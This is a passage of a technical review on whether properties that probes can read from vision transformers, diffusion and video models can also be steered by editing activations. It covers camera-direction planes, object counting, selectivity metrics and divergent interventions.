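Wang and colleagues' model with random word vectors generated each image in 14 steps. The relation head was active from the first step, before the image contained any objects, and the shape head became active around steps 4 to 8. In one example, the objects became clearly visible at their final positions around steps 4 to 6. The model therefore marked a location before drawing the object there.

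FLUX relied on the text mainly at the start of denoising. Mazur and colleagues traced what influenced 20 image features at each of the four denoising steps. On average, the text stream supplied 89.9% of the total influence on these features at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of 36 images, but the same edit during the last two steps never removed it.

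That experiment removed an object rather than moving one. The "left" and "right" edits ran at all four steps, so they don't show when location became fixed. A late text edit may also fail because the image tokens have stopped using the text. A late edit to the image tokens could still work, but neither study of diffusion transformers tested that for location.

The timing may also differ between generators. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text stream still supplied about 36% of the influence at the last step examined, so text edits might work for longer there. Tinaz and colleagues expect diffusion transformers to behave like their U-Net. They also suggest that edits might work better without skip connections, which let information bypass the edits, but they didn't test either prediction.

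A late edit has to undo more of the image. If a generator has nearly finished drawing the white square, moving it means filling the old position with black and drawing a complete square at the new one, with enough steps left to make both look right. At the first step, there is no square to erase, so changing where the network will draw it may be enough.

The early stage, when an edit can move an object, is also when an edit can most easily change the rest of the scene, because that is still undecided too. When Tinaz and colleagues tried to change only the style of an image, early edits altered the composition without reliably producing the style. The average perceptual distance from the original image (LPIPS) was 0.653 for early style edits and 0.385 for middle ones, which also achieved the style more often.

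## Properties that can be read but not controlled

Several of the edits described so far failed even though a probe could read the target property accurately. A probe doesn't test how the rest of the network uses an activation.

Suppose a network stores the white square's x coordinate in two tokens, but later layers use only the second. A probe trained on the first token can predict x perfectly, yet editing that token doesn't move the square. If later layers use both tokens, editing one leaves them with different values of x, and the output may still match the unedited one.

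*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, separates three claims of increasing strength. A property is decodable if a probe predicts it on ordinary inputs. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still predicts it after a controlled change to the input. For example, if the robot's target was always a red mug in the training data, a probe could score well by always giving the mug's coordinates, but it would fail when the instruction was to pick up a blue bowl. A property is steerable only if editing the activation changes what the model does.

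### A ViT that counts objects

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a 12-layer ViT to count up to ten black objects. Each object filled either one patch or three in a row, and all other patches were empty, so it was clear which tokens belonged to which object. The model reached 100% accuracy on training and test images.

They then used activation patching between two images, one with a square (A) and a rectangle (B), and the other with only A. Copying B's tokens into the image without B changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and copying the empty tokens into the image with B changed it from 2 to 1. Both edits worked only in the early layers.

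Both images contain A in the same place, so copying A's token doesn't add or remove an object. But in the middle layers, copying A's token from the two-object image made the model answer 2 for the one-object image, and the reverse copy made it answer 1 for the two-object image. By those layers, A's token must contain information about the rest of the image. Copying the CLS token changed the answer only in the final layers.

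The accuracy of linear probes for the total count did not match the effect of copying tokens. In the middle layers, a probe on the CLS token was more than 90% accurate, but copying that token had no effect. Probes on object tokens were inaccurate in those layers, although copying object tokens did change the count. These probes passed 90% accuracy only in the final layers, where copying object tokens no longer changed the count.

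The final-layer result partly follows from the architecture. The classifier uses only the CLS token, so editing a patch token after the last attention step cannot affect the answer.

Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information from the patch tokens to the CLS token in the middle layers, though they call this explanation preliminary. That information could overwrite the edit, as may have happened after early edits in LeWorldModel. Blocking attention from the patch tokens to the CLS token after the edit would test this.

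The count may be easier to read from the middle-layer object tokens than the probe results suggest. The probes had to identify the exact count out of ten, while changing the answer from 1 to 2 may require only a signal that there are more objects.

Tests with more objects fit this reading. In one pair, the first image had a rectangle and three squares, and the second had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's tokens from the first image into the second raised the second image's count to 2 at layers 6 to 8 (numbered from 0), but not to 4. Copying one square's token as well raised the count to 3 at layers 6 and 7. A probe that only had to distinguish one object from several would show whether this cruder information can be read from the tokens.

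### Viewing direction with the objects held still

In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) studied the direction from which a camera views two objects. Normally the objects move across the image as the camera moves, so a probe could infer the direction from their positions. To prevent this, Ding rendered a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor and adjusted the camera's aim and zoom for each view to keep the spheres' centres at the same two pixels. Only the spheres' apparent sizes, the shading, the shadows and the look of the floor changed.

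The viewing direction is an angle α. Because 0° and 360° are the same direction, no single steering direction can represent a full turn, so Ding used the pair (cos α, sin α), a point on a circle. For each view, Ding averaged the tokens at each sphere's centre, subtracted one sphere's average from the other's, and removed the mean over that camera path. Ding then fitted the resulting vector h̃ as

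h̃ ≈ (cos α)w₁ + (sin α)w₂

The vectors w₁ and w₂ are the same for all scenes and span a plane. As the camera circles the spheres, the fitted vector moves from w₁ at 0° to w₂ at 90°, then to −w₁ at 180° and −w₂ at 270°.

Ding tested eight frozen models. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in h̃ that α predicts in unseen scenes. The other columns give the average error of a separate linear probe that predicts α from a single image. Ding fitted these probes on circular camera paths and tested them on elliptical ones, which included positions far from any training camera. Random guessing would give an average error of 90°.

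| Model | Type | Plane R² | Error near training cameras (°) | Error far from them (°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | diffusion transformer | 0.71 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| SD3-medium | diffusion transformer | 0.87 | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| DiT-XL/2 | diffusion transformer | 0.68 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | diffusion U-Net | 0.52 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| DINOv2 | encoder | 0.69 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| MAE | masked image model | 0.53 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
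| CLIP | encoder | 0.54 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| SigLIP | encoder | 0.41 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Measured spheres and shadows | small neural network | – | 2.4 | 63.4 |

The last row is a control that received only measurements of the spheres and their shadows. It did as well as the models near the training cameras, so accuracy there doesn't show that a model represents anything beyond these simple cues. It failed far from those cameras, while the probes for seven of the eight models stayed within about 8°. This result is much stronger evidence that direction is readable than an ordinary probe score.

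However, the result depends on the objects. With cylinders, the error for PixArt-α far from the training cameras was 67.8°. With scanned household objects, each pair of objects had its own plane, and no model had one plane that suited different pairs. Even if the plane controlled the view for spheres, one pair of steering directions wouldn't work across different pairs of real objects.

### Removing and rotating the plane

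Ding edited the plane in PixArt-α only in the tokens at the spheres, after block 6, where the plane was clearest. To remove the plane, Ding replaced each token's position in it with the training average. The main control removed six other directions, which together accounted for 34% of the tokens' variation, slightly more than the plane's 31%.

The table gives the error of probes that read α from later blocks and the size of the change in the model's noise prediction, its output at each denoising step.

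| Edit at block 6 | Block 7 (°) | Block 12 (°) | Last block (°) | Change in noise prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Remove the plane | 36.6 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 3.75 |
| Remove six control directions | 8.8 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 14.28 |
| Remove a random plane | 7.0 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 0.68 |
| Rotate the plane by 180° | 95.2 | 46.7 | 28.8 | 2.61 |
| Rotate a random plane by 180° | 27.1 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 1.71 |

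Removing the plane raised the error at block 7 from 6.7° to 36.6°, while removing the larger control subspace raised it only to 8.8°. Later blocks therefore receive direction information from the plane. Ding concludes that most of their direction information comes through it, but this seems too strong, because by the last block the error had fallen to 13.1°, much closer to the unedited 7.1° than to the error expected from guessing. Later blocks can apparently recover the direction from elsewhere, such as the floor and shadow tokens or other activation directions within the sphere tokens.

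Removing the plane also changed the noise prediction only about a quarter as much as removing the control directions did (last column). The plane matters a great deal for reading direction but less for the model's output.

Rotating the plane was meant to reverse the original direction, so the decoded angles should have been about 180° from the original. They were 95.2° away on average at block 7 and only 28.8° away by the last block, so the later blocks mostly restored the original direction.

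Ding describes the angles at block 7 as lying about 90° from both the old and the new direction. These directions are opposite, so any angle's distances from them add up to 180°, and an average near 90° from one always means an average near 90° from the other. The edit may have left every view halfway between the two directions, or it may have flipped half the views completely and left the rest unchanged. The spread of the angles would distinguish these cases.

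### Trying to turn the camera

Ding next edited the plane while PixArt-α regenerated a known render, to test whether the plane controls the picture. Regenerating the render requires the starting noise that leads to it, which Ding estimated with DDIM inversion.

DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model) is a way to run a diffusion model without adding new randomness at each step, so each starting noise leads to exactly one image. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write one step as

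x(t−1) = m x(t) + n ε(x(t), t)

Here x(t) is the noisy image at step t, ε is the network's noise prediction, and m and n are known numbers for that step. Solving for the noisier image gives

x(t) = [x(t−1) − n ε(x(t), t)] / m

The unknown x(t) is still on the right-hand side. DDIM inversion uses x(t−1) there instead, on the assumption that the noise prediction changes little between neighbouring steps.

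For example, suppose an image is a single number, m is 1, n is −0.2, and the network's noise prediction equals its input. A step from 10 gives 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 8. Inverting 8 gives 8 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 instead of 10, and repeating the original step from 9.6 gives 7.68 instead of 8. *FreeInv* (2025) describes how these errors accumulate over the steps. Zeng and colleagues found that the errors were largest near the clean image, even with 1,000 steps.

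Ding inverted 16 test renders and kept the eight that PixArt-α reproduced faithfully. The other eight came out clearly different even without an edit. For the eight kept, Ding set the sphere tokens' position in the plane to that of a view 90° or 180° away, in blocks 2 to 12 at every denoising step.

Ding measured the result by matching each output to the most similar true render of the same scene. Edits meant to turn the view by 90° moved it by 1.9° on average and 7.2° at most. Edits meant to turn it by 180° moved it by 1.0° on average and 4.5° at most. The relative sizes of the two spheres also hardly changed, although a real turn would have changed them substantially.

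The edit altered the spheres' material, the shadows and the texture of the ground, so nearly all of the visible change was off-target.

In a second test, Ding adjusted the noisy image instead of the activations. At each denoising step, the method changed the image to move a probe's reading towards a view 90° away. The reading came within 10° of the target, but the image's viewpoint stayed the same. The spheres changed colour, and at higher strengths the floor and lighting deteriorated. An edit can therefore bring a probe's reading close to its target without producing the property that the probe is meant to measure.

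### Why the view stayed still

Ding's explanation is that the plane holds direction information only at the spheres, while the viewpoint of the generated picture depends on evidence across the floor, shadows and background. In the second test, the spheres covered 5% of the image but received 42% of the total adjustment. The floor and background covered 90.5% and received 52%, which was spread too thinly to change the perspective.

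These figures fit the explanation but don't test it, because the probe used only the sphere tokens. The adjustments would concentrate on the spheres regardless of where PixArt-α gets its viewpoint from.

Alternatively, the edit may have changed too few dimensions. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found that the video encoder V-JEPA 2 has a similar circle for the direction in which a ball moves. Editing only that circle didn't effectively change the decoded direction. They then trained a probe for direction, removed what it had used from the activations, trained another on the remainder, and repeated this many times.

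Before the edit, the average error from the target direction was 82.9°. Editing the activations with up to five of these probes left it above 50°, while using 20 reduced it to 11.9°. Joseph and colleagues measured the error with a separate probe trained on other videos, which makes the test fairer. But they applied that probe directly to the edited activations, so the result doesn't show that later layers would follow the edit, and V-JEPA 2 produces no picture.

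The starting noise may also have preserved the original view. Ding chose noise from which PixArt-α reproduces the original render, and in the layout studies, generators fixed an object's position early. An edit that fails from this noise might still affect an image generated from fresh noise.

Three changes to Ding's experiment would help to separate these explanations:

- fit similar planes for the floor, shadow and background tokens, and edit them together with the sphere tokens
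- edit only the sphere tokens, but along many more directions
- repeat the original edit from fresh noise, and compare many samples with and without it.

If only the first change turned the view, Ding's explanation would have strong support. If the second change turned it, the sphere tokens could control the view, but the plane was too small a part of them to do so. If the third change turned it, the inverted noise had been keeping the view fixed.

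### Readable and influential blocks in video models

In video generators too, the blocks where a property is easiest to read may not be those that most affect the output. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of three video diffusion transformers to distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as those where an object vanishes behind a screen. To get activations for existing videos, they ran the generators backwards, much as in DDIM inversion.

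They then disturbed one block at a time while the model generated a video:

h′ = h + 0.5sε

Here, s is the spread of the numbers in the token h, and ε is random noise. They inverted the new video and measured how much more strongly the probes rated it as impossible.

| Model | Number of blocks | Most readable block | Blocks where noise had the most effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAN-1.3B | 30 | 22 | early, especially 3 to 5 |
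| CogVideoX-2B | 30 | 21 | the first few |
| LTX-2B | 28 | 17 | early and late |

Esmati and colleagues suggest that the models establish physical structure early and pass it on, and that it becomes easiest to read later. But noise in an early block also passes through more of the network, so it may damage every property more. This could explain the early peaks, though not the late one in LTX-2B. Measuring how the same noise affects an unrelated property, such as colour, would show whether the early blocks matter especially for physics.

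The probes may also rate any badly distorted video as impossible. Because the noise has no intended direction, the experiment can't show that an early edit could make a video more plausible or change a chosen physical property.

The study also found that a faithful reconstruction doesn't guarantee accurate activations. When Esmati and colleagues inverted videos in 20 steps instead of 100, the reconstructions lost only a little quality, but the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 57%, close to chance. Ding's eight faithful renders could have a similar problem, since Ding selected them by how closely the reconstructed pixels matched the originals.

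### When the probe also measures success

Scoring an edit with the same probe used to choose it can hide the gap between reading a property and controlling it. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) trained a probe to detect impossible videos at layer 5 of the encoder VideoMAE, then added the probe's weight vector to the activations. The probe's estimated probability that a video was impossible rose to 1, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0. Any linear probe responds this way to a strong enough edit along its weights.

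Alam also reports that editing layers 6 to 11 had no effect, and concludes that VideoMAE represents physics in earlier layers. But the score came from the probe at layer 5, and editing a later layer can't change the activations at layer 5. These edits would have had no effect on the score wherever VideoMAE represents physics.

Measuring the model's answers is better but can still mislead. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026), a probe read vertical direction from a vision-language model with 94% accuracy, while the model's answers were only 59% correct, against 50% for guessing. Correcting the activations raised the accuracy of the answers to 79%. The same correction helped about as much when the researchers replaced the picture with a blank grey image, so the gain doesn't show that the model had started to use the direction information in the picture.

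Readable information sometimes affects a model's answer. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) tested four vision-language models on diagrams. It took the activations where probes were most accurate and replaced them with an average over the whole dataset. The models then answered fewer questions correctly about the colour and shape of the diagrams' nodes and the colour of their edges. This shows that the models needed something in those activations, but not that writing "red" into the activation of a blue node would make a model answer "red".

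## Measuring whether only one property changed

To judge an edit, a researcher has to know how much the target property changed and how much everything else did. Most studies of ViTs measure the target change more carefully than the other changes, and every common measure misses some kinds of error.

### What each measure can miss

Running a classifier on the edited images gives a simple success rate. But the classifier has to put every image into one of its fixed categories, which is why Sun and Yuan's distorted shapes were counted as hearts. It also doesn't measure how much a property changed within a category. If it only distinguishes left from right, moving the white square 10 pixels past the centre scores the same as moving it 60.

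A probe on the edited activation measures how much a property changed, and it needs no image decoder. But the probe's reading can reach the target even when the image doesn't change, as happened when Ding tried to turn the camera.

With drawn images, a researcher can compare the result with the true target image. This detects every visible error, but a single distance between the two images doesn't show which property is wrong. Suppose the white square, 32 pixels wide, stops 4 pixels short of its target. Two strips of 4 by 32 pixels are then wrong, for a total of 256 pixels. If the square reaches the target but turns into a disc 32 pixels across, only the corners are wrong, which is about 220 pixels. The edit that changed the shape therefore gets a better score than the one that kept it.

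Re-encoding the decoded picture tests whether the change survives decoding. Gu and colleagues summarise their re-encoding results partly with a rank correlation between edit strength and the feature's response. This correlation doesn't measure the size of the response, so an edit whose effect grows steadily from 0.001 to 0.002 scores a perfect 1.

People can notice damage that nobody thought to measure, but they usually answer coarse questions, such as which half of the image contains an object. Automatic judges can miss fine detail. When Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra more evidence about features of bird photographs, the accuracy of predicting from its written descriptions which photograph would activate a feature rose from 62.9% to 67.3%. But the descriptions' CLIP scores, which measure how well a text matches an image, stayed at about 0.20. CLIP scores could also miss a small off-target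 change in an edited picture.

For models that answer questions, the usual measure is a changed answer. *When Do Frozen VLMs Respond to Image-Free Object-Token Edits?* (2026) corrects this for general disruption. To test whether deleting an object's tokens removes the object, it computes

SEL = ΔP(relevant) − ΔP(irrelevant)

Each term is the fall in the probability that the model says the object is present. The first comes from deleting the object's own tokens, and the second from deleting tokens that don't matter to the question. If the falls are 0.6 and 0.2, SEL is 0.4. The study also moves objects across the midline of the image and has the model say where they are. Neither test would detect a change that the question doesn't cover, such as a new colour.

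### Defining selectivity

A formula for selectivity first needs a common scale for the changes, because pixels and degrees aren't comparable. One option is to divide each change by the property's normal variation:

δ(p) = |change in p| / σ(p)

Here σ(p) is the standard deviation of property p over ordinary images. For a target property t, there are then two natural definitions:

- S(average) = δ(t) / the average δ(p) of the other properties
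- S(largest) = δ(t) / the largest δ(p) among the other properties

A study must take the absolute value of each image's change before averaging over images. Otherwise, an edit that enlarges half of the squares and shrinks the other half can appear to leave size unchanged. Shape is categorical and has no standard deviation, so a study can instead report the share of images in which shape changed.

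The two definitions can give very different results. This table uses invented numbers for an edit that should move the white square 32 pixels to the right.

| Property | Change | Normal variation | Scaled change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position (target) | 32 pixels | 40 pixels | 0.80 |
| Vertical position | 2 pixels | 40 pixels | 0.05 |
| Width | 6 pixels | 10 pixels | 0.60 |
| Rotation | 2° | 25° | 0.08 |
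| Brightness of the square | 3 levels | 100 levels | 0.03 |
| Brightness of the background | 4 levels | 100 levels | 0.04 |

The five off-target changes average 0.16, so S(average) is 0.80 / 0.16 = 5. The largest is 0.60, so S(largest) is only 1.3. The edit looks selective by S(average), although it made the square almost a fifth wider. Adding five more properties that the edit didn't change would double S(average) to 10 and leave S(largest) unchanged.

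Gu and colleagues' score has the same weakness because it averages over thousands of other features. It also doesn't scale each feature by its normal variation.

The largest change is a good measure for a short list of properties chosen in advance, but a poor one for thousands of features, because at least one of them will probably change a lot by chance. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (2018) combines the largest change with an average in a score for image encoders. The method holds one property at a fixed value, varies the others, and finds the largest shift in the part of the code that represents the fixed property. It repeats this for each value of that property and averages the results. Complete datasets such as dSprites, which contain every combination of property values, make this easy.

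Any ratio also needs the target change reported beside it, because an edit too weak to see can still score well.

### Scoring change and preservation separately

*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for language models, uses two scores instead of the ratio. The cause score is the share of edits that give the target attribute its new value, and the isolation score measures how often the other attributes keep their original values. *SAEBench* (2025) applies this test to sparse autoencoders and gives the example of making a model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language.

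RAVEL's final score is the average of its cause and isolation scores. An edit that does nothing would score 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, for an average of 0.5. Copying Tokyo's whole activation could score 1 for cause and 0 for isolation, which gives the same average, so readers need both scores. On the part of RAVEL included in *MIB*, copying the whole activation failed completely because the other attributes had to stay fixed.

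In *TEVI*, Mahajan, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a small ViT. They trained a CLIP model on images of handwritten digits that varied in six attributes, including colour and stroke thickness, with 26 possible values in total. They then trained an SAE on the final image embedding, with one feature for each value. Setting the three thickness features to zero lowered thickness classification accuracy to about chance, while accuracy for the other five attributes stayed close to its original level.

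Checking every labelled attribute is a strength of this test. But the classifier compared each edited embedding with CLIP's text embeddings for the attribute values, which Mahajan and colleagues had also used as the SAE's feature directions, so the test scored each edit with the same vectors that defined it. Classification accuracy also depends only on which category ranks first, so the evidence for "red" could weaken considerably without changing the score.

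In a second version, the SAE learned its own directions, and a small network used a caption to decide which features to keep. Attributes named in the caption stayed readable, while accuracy in reading the others fell to near chance. Masking the embedding's raw numbers in the same way had almost no effect. Both versions only remove information, and neither sets an attribute to a chosen value or produces a picture.

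### Independent measurement and the choice of strength

If a model helped choose an edit, its measurements will tend to overstate how well the edit worked. For example, a probe for horizontal position may partly respond to size. An edit along its weights may then enlarge a square, and the probe's output will change as if the square had moved. A second probe fitted to the same activations may have the same fault. A different encoder is less likely to have it, and for drawn shapes a researcher can measure position and area directly from the pixels.

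Xu and colleagues' use of SigLIP 2 has this problem, as does Gu and colleagues' re-encoding, which uses the same encoder and SAE that supplied the edit.

Testing an edit at only one strength can also mislead. *SALVE* (2025) suppressed single classes in a ViT classifier. As the edit grew stronger, accuracy on the target class stayed stable and then dropped sharply past a threshold, while accuracy on the other classes was largely unaffected. The edit would have looked useless if it had been tested only below that threshold. Off-target changes can have thresholds too, so a study should report both target and off-target changes over the whole range of strengths, including those that ruin the image.

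Testing the full range of strengths also lets researchers compare methods fairly, at strengths that produce about the same target change. Gu and colleagues compared selectivity this way. Researchers who pick one best strength should choose it on one set of images and report the result on another.

### Controls

For any edit that passes through an image decoder, the basic reference is the unedited reconstruction.

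Adding a random vector of the same size as the edit shows how much effect any disturbance of that size would have. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) describes vectors built to make a language model reason like a Kantian or a utilitarian. At their natural lengths, these vectors did no better than a random one when added at a single layer.

The same study compared vectors for competing targets. Vectors built by contrasting a framework with neutral text pushed the answers in the same direction regardless of the framework, so only the Kantian vectors looked selective. A ViT study could compare its vector for "right" with vectors for "up" and "larger". If all three moved the square to the right, the first vector's success would be weak evidence of how the network represents horizontal position.

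Random directions are a weak control for edits that remove information, because they may contain almost none. Ding's random plane held only 0.2% of the variation in the sphere tokens, so a control subspace with as much variation as the viewing-direction plane was a much stricter test.

Testing on held-out images shows whether a direction works only on the images used to fit it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used one set of examples to estimate the edit, another to choose its layer and a third to measure its effect.

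The table compares the main studies. "Examples" means that the evidence is a selection of pictures.

| Study | Target property | Measure of success | Off-target check | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Yuan | shape, horizontal position | shape classifier, examples | examples | validation images |
| orikabeli | arm and block position | readout heads | readouts of other properties | random edits |
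| Lepori and colleagues | colour, shape | same-different answer | none beyond the answer | wrong donor object, random values |
| Savietto and colleagues | colour, coloured shape | changed answer | second object, in one task | probe vectors |
| Gu and colleagues | SAE feature | re-encoding | average change in other features | unedited reconstruction, gradient of equal size |
| Xu and colleagues | colour, texture, local state | SigLIP 2 inside the mask | LPIPS outside the mask | dense direction, target prompt |
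| Arnold and Gröbner | open or filled notch | match with ideal completions | none | other heads, results not shown |
| Mazur and colleagues | left or right position | human annotators | layout, image quality | reversed edit |
| Wang and colleagues | spatial relation | automatic image check | shape and colour accuracy | other text encoders |
| Tinaz and colleagues | quarter of the image | segmentation model | examples | other denoising stages |
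| Ding | viewing direction | nearest true render | sphere sizes, examples | random planes and probes |
| Mahajan and colleagues | stroke thickness | CLIP classification | five other attributes | unedited embedding |

The blog post by orikabeli comes closest to measuring every property of the scene on its own.

### Activations that no image produces

An edit can pass all these checks and still work by giving the network activations that no image would produce. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant and colleagues call such activations divergent and argue that common methods routinely create them.

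Swapping coordinates between natural activations can cause divergence. Suppose natural activations have two numbers and fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), both natural, gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex regions, only boxes aligned with the coordinates avoid this problem.

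They also measured divergence in language models for difference-of-means edits, SAEs and Boundless DAS. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the distance between altered and natural activations was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. In the SAE test, they replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions without changing any feature, so the test measured reconstruction error. Stevens and colleagues and Gu and colleagues add that error back in their SAE edits, which would avoid this part of the divergence.

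Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect what the rest of the network computes. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v has no effect. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of one of the activation's values, replacing 5 with 2 has no effect, even if 2 never occurs alongside the other values.

A correct answer is misleading when the edit produces it in a way that natural activations do not. Grant and colleagues construct a network with two classes. Class A produces the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B produces (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The next layer has three units, and the network answers "A" if any of them is active. Natural class-A activations switch on unit 1 or unit 2, but never unit 3.

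The difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which switches on only unit 3. This changes the answer to "A", as intended, but no natural input activates unit 3. Adding the difference to the second class-B activation switches on unit 1, which a natural class-A input can also activate. Both edits succeed, so they count equally toward the success rate.

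As a test, Grant and colleagues move the edited activation to the nearest blend of natural class-A activations. The answer then returns to "B", and they conclude that divergence had caused the effect. This argument is flawed because the nearest blend, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is just the average of the two class-A activations. It doesn't switch on any unit, and it isn't a natural activation either. The same step also cancels the edit that worked through unit 1.

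Divergence can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the edited activation produces a third class when an extra input is between 0.75 and 1. The same input never produces that class without the edit. Similarly, a ViT edit could move a square cleanly on a black background but deform it on a textured one, so the test images need to vary in more than the target property.

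### Keeping edits close to natural activations

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is a counterfactual latent (CL) loss. For each edit, they average natural activations that already have the intended combination of values, and call the result h(CL). Training then penalises the edited activation h′ for differing from it:

L = ½|h′ − h(CL)|² − ½cos(h′, h(CL))

The cosine term is largest when the two vectors point the same way. In a Boundless DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small amount of this loss reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. A larger weight isn't always better, because this loss competes with the loss that trains the swap to produce the right answer.

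They also tried a version of the loss that applies only to the swapped directions, using artificial activations made of two meaningful numbers and 16 noise values. Training with this loss alone, instead of the usual DAS loss, reduced the earth mover's distance along the meaningful directions from 0.032 to 0.007 and raised accuracy from 99.7% to 99.9%.

The benefit was clearer when the swap was trained on one group of classes and tested on another with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, divergence explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new group. The runs used three combinations of losses, which may account for part of this relationship.

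Grant and colleagues didn't test the remedy on a ViT, and they caution that less divergence doesn't rule out unnatural routes. Sun and Yuan's results are another reason for caution, because their shapes came out distorted even though their delta loss is twice the first term of the CL loss when each edit has a single target image.

A simpler check is to compare the size of an edit with the natural change it imitates. Shih and colleagues did this for two language models, Qwen and Llama, using vectors that steer a model towards a task such as translation. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and they had little effect when scaled down to natural size. For drawn images, the natural change is easy to compute because it is the difference between the activations of the original and target images.

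Shih and colleagues also tested whether an edit changes what a model computes next. They trained language models to track a state through a series of moves, edited the stored state, and checked whether the model applied the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly, so the edit hadn't forced one fixed answer.

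LeWorldModel would allow the same test on images. After editing the arm's position, a researcher could give the predictor several different actions. If the edit changed the position the model uses, each predicted frame should show the arm moving from its new position and the block staying where it was.
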